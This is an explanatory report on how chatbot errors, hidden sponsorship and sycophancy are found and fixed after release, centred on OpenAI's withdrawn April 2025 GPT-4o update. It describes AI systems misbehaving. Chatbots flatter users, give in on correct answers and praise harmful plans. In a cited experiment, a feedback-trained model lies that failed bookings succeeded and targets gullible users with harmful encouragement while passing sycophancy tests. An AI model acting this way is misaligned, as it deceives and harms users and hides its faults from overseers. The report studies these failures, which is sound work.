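# Whether errors, hidden advertising and flattery in AI chatbots are detected and corrected after release

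## How a released chatbot's faults are found and fixed

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers questions and does small tasks in ordinary language, and anyone can use it through a website or app. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Their makers keep changing them for as long as people use them, partly to add features and partly to fix faults that nobody caught before release.

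Some faults will always remain when a chatbot is released. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the main reasons. Companies mostly test in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do, and a chatbot can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. A good deal of the fault-finding therefore happens after release, when the public is using the chatbot. Whether this works depends on the fault, because users are not equally likely to complain about a false date, a hotel recommendation that the hotel secretly paid for and an over-generous verdict on their business plan.

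### The parts of a deployed chatbot

What a user experiences as one program is really several, and the company can change each of them separately.

The core of a chatbot is its trained model, a huge set of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the program continues a text in useful ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Engineers take a model that has had a first, general round of training and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals may track, for example, whether an answer is correct or whether users like it. Changing the weights means more training and then more testing. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at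 the time, had only five major updates in about its first year. Going back to an earlier version is quicker, but helps only if that version didn't have the fault.

The system prompt is text that the operator gives the model before a conversation starts, and users normally never see it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's system prompt includes up-to-date facts about the company's products and encouragement to discuss topics factually. Anthropic publishes one version for current models, but not the versions used when web search is on. Rewriting a prompt doesn't require training the model, so it is useful for emergency repairs. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt by late Sunday night, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

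Many chatbots also search the web and pass the results to the model, so a bad page can cause a false answer even when the model's weights have no new fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake, and kept denying that there had been a recent one in the user's area. Fresher sources would have helped, and so would training or a system prompt that made the model less ready to contradict what the user had just felt.

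Filters are separate programs that screen the user's message or the finished answer and block some of it. A company can quickly add one for something specific, such as a name or topic, and it will work even if the model would still produce the same bad answer. This is a point fix, a change that stops one reported answer or query but leaves the cause in place.

The right fix depends on which part of a chatbot caused the fault, as Grok's problems in July 2025 show. All the diagnoses described here are xAI's own. After an update, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had been included in the system prompt by mistake, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI's new model, Grok 4, then used the same name for a different reason. It had no surname, so when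 users asked for one it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Removing the outdated instruction could not have fixed this, because the name came from search results. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI said it had changed the system prompt to call for independent analysis; Willison (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces xAI's explanation and quotes the new wording. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a fix to the model itself was still to come.

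### Detection, diagnosis, fix, retest

The feedback loop from a faulty answer to a changed system has four stages. Detection means that a person or program notices the fault and a report reaches someone who can act on it. Diagnosis means finding which part of the system caused it. Fixing means changing the system. Retesting means asking the system the same or equivalent questions again to see whether the fault is gone.

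A fault that users notice early can still take weeks to diagnose. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's models, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, each affecting different users at different times. The model's weights had not changed. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, and neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problem at first. One of the three changes was a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, it worsened the code the tool wrote, and Anthropic removed it four days later. This is a good reason to retest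 more than the behaviour a prompt change is meant to affect.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a fix. One participant in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report complained that it is often unclear what the plan is once monitoring finds an anomaly.

Retesting a fix is difficult because a chatbot's answers vary. If a fault shows up in one answer out of five, a single retest will miss it four times out of five, and ten retests in a row will all miss it about one time in nine. Someone also has to grade the new answers, and companies and researchers increasingly use another AI model to do it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models rewrite faulty answers from real conversations, once with the user's correction in view and once without. In cases where only the version with the correction repaired the fault,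 an AI judge preferred that version just 34% of the time when a large model had done the rewriting, and 54% when a small one had. These figures are rough, since human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of what counted as repaired. Still, a judge that performs like this could easily approve a failed fix.

A retest can also start from real conversations instead of a list of known faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model before launch, counting the bad answers, and counting again on real traffic after launch. The method can't be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so a product with hundreds of millions of users could still give many bad answers of a kind too rare to measure.

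### The channels that feed the loop

Word of a fault can reach the company from its own product or from outside.

Users can report a fault most directly by clicking thumbs-down under an answer, but few people rate answers at all. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of a programming assistant inside Google by 372 developers, who rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Consumers may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to rate more often. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a user who believes a false answer leaves the conversation just as a satisfied user does. Satisfied users often leave without comment, which is why positive feedback made up only 1.25% of user messages in the data behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025).

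An A/B test randomly gives users one of two versions of a system and compares the results. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a full launch and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These all measure what users like, which is a decent stand-in for quality as long as users can tell good answers from bad ones.

In log monitoring, the company searches stored conversations for signs of trouble, without waiting for users to report it. In the version Sheahan describes, AI models pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether the chatbot did something wrong. The chatbot was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in those conversations as in others, and in some of them the user seemed not to have noticed the fault.

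Researchers and journalists outside the company don't have access to a chatbot's conversation logs. They can ask it a fixed set of questions and grade the answers, or run a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated user accounts to record what a service shows them. Either method can show that a fault exists. Working out what share of all real conversations it affects is much harder for outsiders, because only the company has a representative sample of those conversations.

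Press reports collect complaints that would otherwise stay scattered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the discontent with Claude in *Fortune* on 14 April, six days before Anthropic had resolved the last of the three Claude Code problems. The company was already investigating, so the press did not alert it to the problems. Reporters choose what to cover, and another workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said that tracking AI incidents depends heavily on news coverage.

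That leaves formal complaints and lawsuits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. A ruling like that gives a company a strong reason to repair its system, but its engineers still have to work out which part to repair.

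### Why the three faults differ in visibility

A factual error is a false statement that the chatbot presents as true. Catching one often takes someone who knows the subject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) checked a small set of conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, of which 9 contained at least one error. Twelve answers are too few to establish an error rate. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Some were false statistics that reputable reference works also repeat, so looking them up would have seemed to confirm them. Users sometimes chose the answer with the most errors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept pressing the chatbot until it made something up.

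Most people say they check AI output for mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. These figures are self-reported, however, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, which would not catch errors that look correct. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and point out that any of these can happen without the others. Their review found that general warnings have little effect. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice.

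Hidden sponsorship is a paid preference that shapes an answer without the user being told. Labelled advertising, such as the kind OpenAI sells in ChatGPT, is different as long as it doesn't affect the answer. Expertise doesn't help a user much in detecting hidden sponsorship. If a chatbot recommends a decent hotel because the hotel paid, every statement in the answer may be true, and a chatbot with no sponsor could have given the same answer. The evidence lies in the pattern over many answers, or in a system prompt or contract that the user can't see, so the user has nothing to report.

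Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A bystander could often spot it, but the only person present is the user, who is pleased by it and may well give the response a thumbs-up, if they rate it at all. Friendliness alone seems to have a similar effect. In the study behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it gave them incorrect information, and some used the chatbot itself to check what it had just told them.

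### An invented example: 1,000 wrong answers

Most of a chatbot's errors can go unfixed because the company never hears about them. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers. Users notice 20% of them (200) and report 5% of those (10). The company diagnoses and fixes half of the reported errors (5), and 80% of the fixes last (4).

| Step | Share that gets through | Answers left | Final number if this step alone lost nothing |
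|---|---|---|---|
| A user notices | 20% | 200 | 20 |
| The user reports it | 5% | 10 | 80 |
| The company diagnoses and fixes it | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| The fix holds | 80% | 4 | 5 |

Out of 1,000 faults, 4 are permanently fixed. Most of them, 800, are never noticed, and 19 out of every 20 that are noticed are never reported. That is by far the highest loss rate of any step, and the last column shows that improving reporting would also help most. Noticing and reporting are both part of detection. If engineers permanently fixed every reported fault, the total would rise from 4 to 10.

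Data from the Google developers provide a rough check on whether 5% is too pessimistic. Nam and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the developers' turns, or some 2,500, expressed displeasure with the assistant. The developers gave about 200 ratings of any kind. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down for one of those 2,500 turns, fewer than one in twelve of the turns would have received one.

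The example is also too pessimistic in treating every wrong answer as a separate fault, since real faults repeat. With these numbers, a fault that affects a single answer has a 1% chance of producing a report, while one that affects 500 answers has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one. Reports therefore work fairly well for common factual errors and badly for rare ones. For hidden sponsorship, the 20% in the first row would fall to nearly zero however often the fault occurred. Sycophancy can have a worse effect on the second row, because if the company rewards answers that users rate highly, a flattered user's thumbs-up leads to more flattery.

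## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it made ChatGPT flatter its users. The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published one account on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May, and *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a wider investigation of ChatGPT's effects on users.

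### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints started almost at once. In a post on 25 April, Altman conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for excessive praise) and promised a fix (reproduced in PC Gamer, 2025).

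Many of the examples that spread that weekend came from people who were trying to expose the chatbot's faults. According to the *Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) describes a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust. None of these users believed the flattery. They were in effect testing the chatbot and posting the results, which helps explain why the fault was noticed so quickly even though flattery normally pleases the people who receive it. Other cases were less obviously jokes. Live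 Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions reassurance for users who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the update was a mistake. That night it released a new system prompt as a stopgap while engineers restored the previous model. Willison (2025) compared the two prompts. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the flattery. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that every user was back on an older version by late Tuesday 29 April.

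### How user ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI gave its first explanation the same day, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify what went wrong in training.

The second account is much more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It has not published the signals or their weights,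 so outsiders can't check the diagnosis.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to spend their savings on opening an umbrella shop in a desert town. The model writes a candid answer pointing out the lack of rain and a flattering one praising the user's courage. The main reward signal scores the candid answer higher, while the score based on users' ratings is higher for the flattering one. Training multiplies the rating score by a weight and adds the result to the main score.

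| | Main score | Rating score | Total, ratings weighted 0 | Total, ratings weighted 0.2 | Total, ratings weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

The candid answer wins when the ratings have a weight of 0.2 and loses when they have a weight of 0.5. The order flips at one third, where the flattering answer's 0.6 advantage in ratings, multiplied by the weight, equals its 0.2 disadvantage in the main score. Above that weight, the candid answer still has the higher main score, but the ratings outweigh it. Real training compares far more than two answers, but the effect is similar. If flattering answers keep scoring higher, the model produces more of them.

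The same numbers show why it isn't enough to test each change separately, as OpenAI often does before combining many small adjustments into one model. With ratings weighted at 0.2, the candid answer still leads by 0.08. Suppose another change gives the flattering answer a bonus of 0.1. On its own, that change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.1. If both go into one update, the flattering answer wins by 0.02. OpenAI describes something like this when it says each change had looked beneficial individually.

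### The checks before release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. The version they released, called HH internally, went through several kinds of checks.

The offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. They covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, but not broadly or deeply enough to catch sycophancy. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, but a sycophantic model can do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

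In A/B tests, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. These results were weaker evidence for the update than they seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind. High ratings in the test showed that this training had worked, but not whether it had been a good idea.

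Expert testers also talk to each new model at length and judge how it behaves. Accounts of what they found differ. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in this testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the fault before release, and more clearly than the company's account suggests.

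OpenAI had no sycophancy test that every new version had to take. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process. This is hard to excuse, since the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Spec had a whole section on it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

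OpenAI weighed good numbers against a few people's misgivings and launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it. A sycophancy score might have given the testers a number to support their concerns. The company also had no formal process for stopping a launch over a model's personality. The numbers in HH's favour mattered commercially, because by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

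### A quick repair and a late discovery

OpenAI fixed the flattery problem quickly. It changed the system prompt about three days after the rollout began and had restored an older model for everyone within about five days. Anthropic took weeks to trace the problems with Claude Code. But OpenAI had an easier job because the fault came with a single release, so engineers could restore the old version before working out what had gone wrong with the new one.

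A rollback only works if the old version is sound, and in this case the old version was only better than the one it replaced. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the version OpenAI went back to, a late March release called GG. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

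ChatGPT had shown signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The *Times* eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how much sycophancy contributed, and HH was in use for only a few days. But they are a reason to worry about the milder flattery of versions that were used for much longer without a comparable outcry.

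OpenAI's two accounts contain no sycophancy measurements for the restored model, so the public had no retest showing whether the rollback had worked. Adler raised that question in May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*.

Detection failed in this case. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the update only after a public outcry. But better detection alone might not have prevented the launch, because the people who approved it knew about the testers' doubts.

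### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first account, OpenAI promised to use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, have users do more testing before release, offer a choice of default personalities, and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. In its second, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, take expert testers' impressions more seriously, and sometimes run an opt-in trial before release. It would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. Most importantly, it would consider blocking a launch over the model's personality or other behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

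The best evidence that OpenAI followed through is its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o. The company had scored answers for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use and made the score a reward signal, so this time training penalised flattery directly. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users than with GPT-4o.

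These are large improvements, and the live figures matter more than the offline ones because they come from what people really asked. But OpenAI did the measuring, called the live results preliminary and published only the relative fall, which doesn't show how common sycophancy was before or after. The company had also trained the model against a sycophancy score, and the graders used in testing could have missed the same subtler flattery as the one used in training. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned of a similar problem in April, when he wrote that GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant" and that more skilful models would be harder to catch.

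Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford checked a related problem in October 2025, when they compared how well GPT-5 and GPT-4o detected mental health issues. They found GPT-5 better, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is reassuring about crises, but it is little evidence of whether ChatGPT still overpraises business plans.

OpenAI has also kept some of its simpler promises. Users can choose among personalities, and the company now publishes detailed reports even on fairly routine updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models, lists no sycophancy evaluation in its contents. It does include tests of emotional reliance and mental health, in which a simulated user talks to the model at length, and a test of factual errors based on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6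 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also reports whether the new model repeats the specific error a user had flagged, which is a proper retest, but of factual errors rather than sycophancy. OpenAI may well still run its sycophancy test internally, but without regular published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement of 2025 has lasted.

The promise about blocking launches is harder to judge, since outsiders rarely hear about a release that didn't happen, but the August 2026 update provides some evidence. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of answers from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default model, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in bad answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.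 As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a good result from live users more weight than a bad result from another test. The live test was better this time, though, because it counted bad answers and didn't just measure whether users were happy.

Some users complain that ChatGPT's flattery is as bad as ever. After such complaints, a journalist tried five ways of provoking it for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* in September 2026 and came away with a better impression. Five informal attempts can't settle the matter, especially if ChatGPT now flatters users only occasionally.

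### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). GPT-4o had just scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's sycophancy test.

OpenAI (2026) says that these users asked for more time to move their work over, particularly creative work, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Others said they felt they had lost a friend. This doesn't mean they wanted to be flattered. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, had said in April that not everyone wants a chatbot that agrees with them, but that people do want one that understands them. In practice it may be hard to provide understanding without agreement.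 OpenAI had also acknowledged in April that trying to make a chatbot supportive can have unintended side effects.

These requests also cast doubt on OpenAI's first explanation of the April failure, which was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. That explanation implies that long-term satisfaction would have been a safer guide. But the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had used it for months and were still very satisfied with it. A company that measured lasting loyalty instead of thumbs-up clicks could still reward a model for telling people what they like to hear.

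Commercial pressure pushed OpenAI in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

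With those changes in place, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, partly because of the newer model's colder personality, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported.

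## What user ratings and user corrections reward

OpenAI concluded that users' ratings had probably made the April 2025 update to GPT-4o more flattering. Researchers had published evidence of this risk a year and a half earlier. User feedback usually favours the better answer, but it is least reliable when users don't know they are wrong.

### How much raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found that five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tended to praise a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. The models also abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

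To see whether human preferences were partly to blame, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's own views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being picked, with everything else equal. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of being picked, but truthfulness also helped.

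Another experiment compared corrections with flattering answers that agreed with a user's mistake. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The flattering answers were very persuasive, each chosen from 4,096 attempts. Both kinds of answer were scored by the preference model used to train Claude 2. A preference model is a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores then serve as a reward signal. The flattering answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

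Human raters, who had no internet access, also usually chose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So ratings can reveal a plain mistake. But these raters were judging somebody else's misconception, and a user who holds the misconception is probably harder to convince.

Researchers at Meta think this account overstates a weak preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users who are right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, on a seven-step scale. The grader matched the majority view of human labellers on 92% of test items. They then applied it to three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used.

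| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

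The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference, so the two groups disagree more about what the preference means than about its size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that much of the preference appears where agreement is appropriate, for example when the user has made a valid factual claim.

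The last column is less reassuring. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like a thumbs-up button in a consumer chatbot, because real users choose between the answers. People in that dataset also had the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, and its overall gap was about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. The Meta study is therefore more reassuring about carefully chosen annotators than about ordinary users.

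### Training on thumbs-up clicks

A preference that is weak on average can still do serious harm if a model learns which users have it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had it talk to users simulated by other AI models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained it on those ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

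In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for harmful plans such as theft or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage the plans. It learned these behaviors in only a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all these situations.

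Real users would rarely all reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mix of users. Only 2% of the users were gullible and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rated sensibly. The model could give each group different answers, and it earned the most approval by giving the gullible users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice.

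Behaviour like this is hard to find by testing. If 2% of users are affected, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, including tests from Sharma and colleagues. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original.

The obvious safeguards didn't work well either. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even as three quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

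These experiments used only simulated users, whose backgrounds made the gullible ones fairly easy to recognise. The results don't show how often commercial chatbots do this, but they do show that a company can't rely on sensible ratings from most of its users to protect the rest.

### Flattering advice gets better marks

Personal advice is hard to rate accurately because there is often no correct answer to check it against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often chatbots take the user's side and how people respond when they do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

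The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first set was 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set was statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deception or forgery, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. Averaged over the three sets, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

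The Reddit result is weak evidence of flattery because the models had to give one of two verdicts, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. Choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time, so this test can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The figures for the other two sets count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice answers. The researchers counted the remaining answers in several ways and always found the models more approving than people, so that finding is fairly secure, though the size of the difference is not.

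Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

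In the live conversations, people who got the supportive version rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes.

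Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced them just as much. A general warning that chatbots can be biased might therefore lower ratings without reducing the influence of flattery.

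The experiments compared flattery with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable, not with a tactful answer that acknowledged the user's feelings while raising the other person's side. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a reasonable dislike of being condemned, especially in the live conversations, where nobody had established who was in the wrong. Still, a company that trained on these ratings would have favoured the version that made people less willing to apologise. Anthropic's study of real conversations suggests that users also give better ratings to those that may weaken their own judgement.

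### When the user corrects the chatbot

Users can also reply that an answer is wrong. This is potentially much more useful than a thumbs-down because the user can explain the mistake. But the user may be wrong, and chatbots often give in anyway.

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London, tested up to 33 models with questions about climate change. The two organisations presented it at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The best models correctly answered 88–96% of questions about basic facts, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

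The researchers then repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 of the models. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, so a model that started at 90% would still be right more than half the time. Every model eventually gave in on some answers. Users didn't need an elaborate argument to get a false answer, since about 80% of the cases in which a model accepted the user's false claim came after the first objection.

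A chatbot that never changed its answers would be no better, because some objections are correct. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues therefore tested models with both misleading and corrective arguments. GPT-4o answered only 27% of a set of knowledge questions correctly under sustained misleading persuasion.

How readily a chatbot should give way depends partly on how often it is right to begin with. In an invented example, users object to half of all wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the chatbot always gives in and adopts the user's view. We can also assume that users who object to a wrong answer know the right one. For every 1,000 answers, the results are:

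| Accuracy before objections | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 110 | 39 | +71 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 96% | 20 | 48 | −28 |

The first figure is roughly the accuracy the climate researchers found in Swahili, and the last is the best models' accuracy on basic facts. Giving in to users helps a weak chatbot but harms a strong one, because a strong one makes few errors for users to correct. As models improve, deferring to users can therefore become harmful, even if users are wrong no more often than before.

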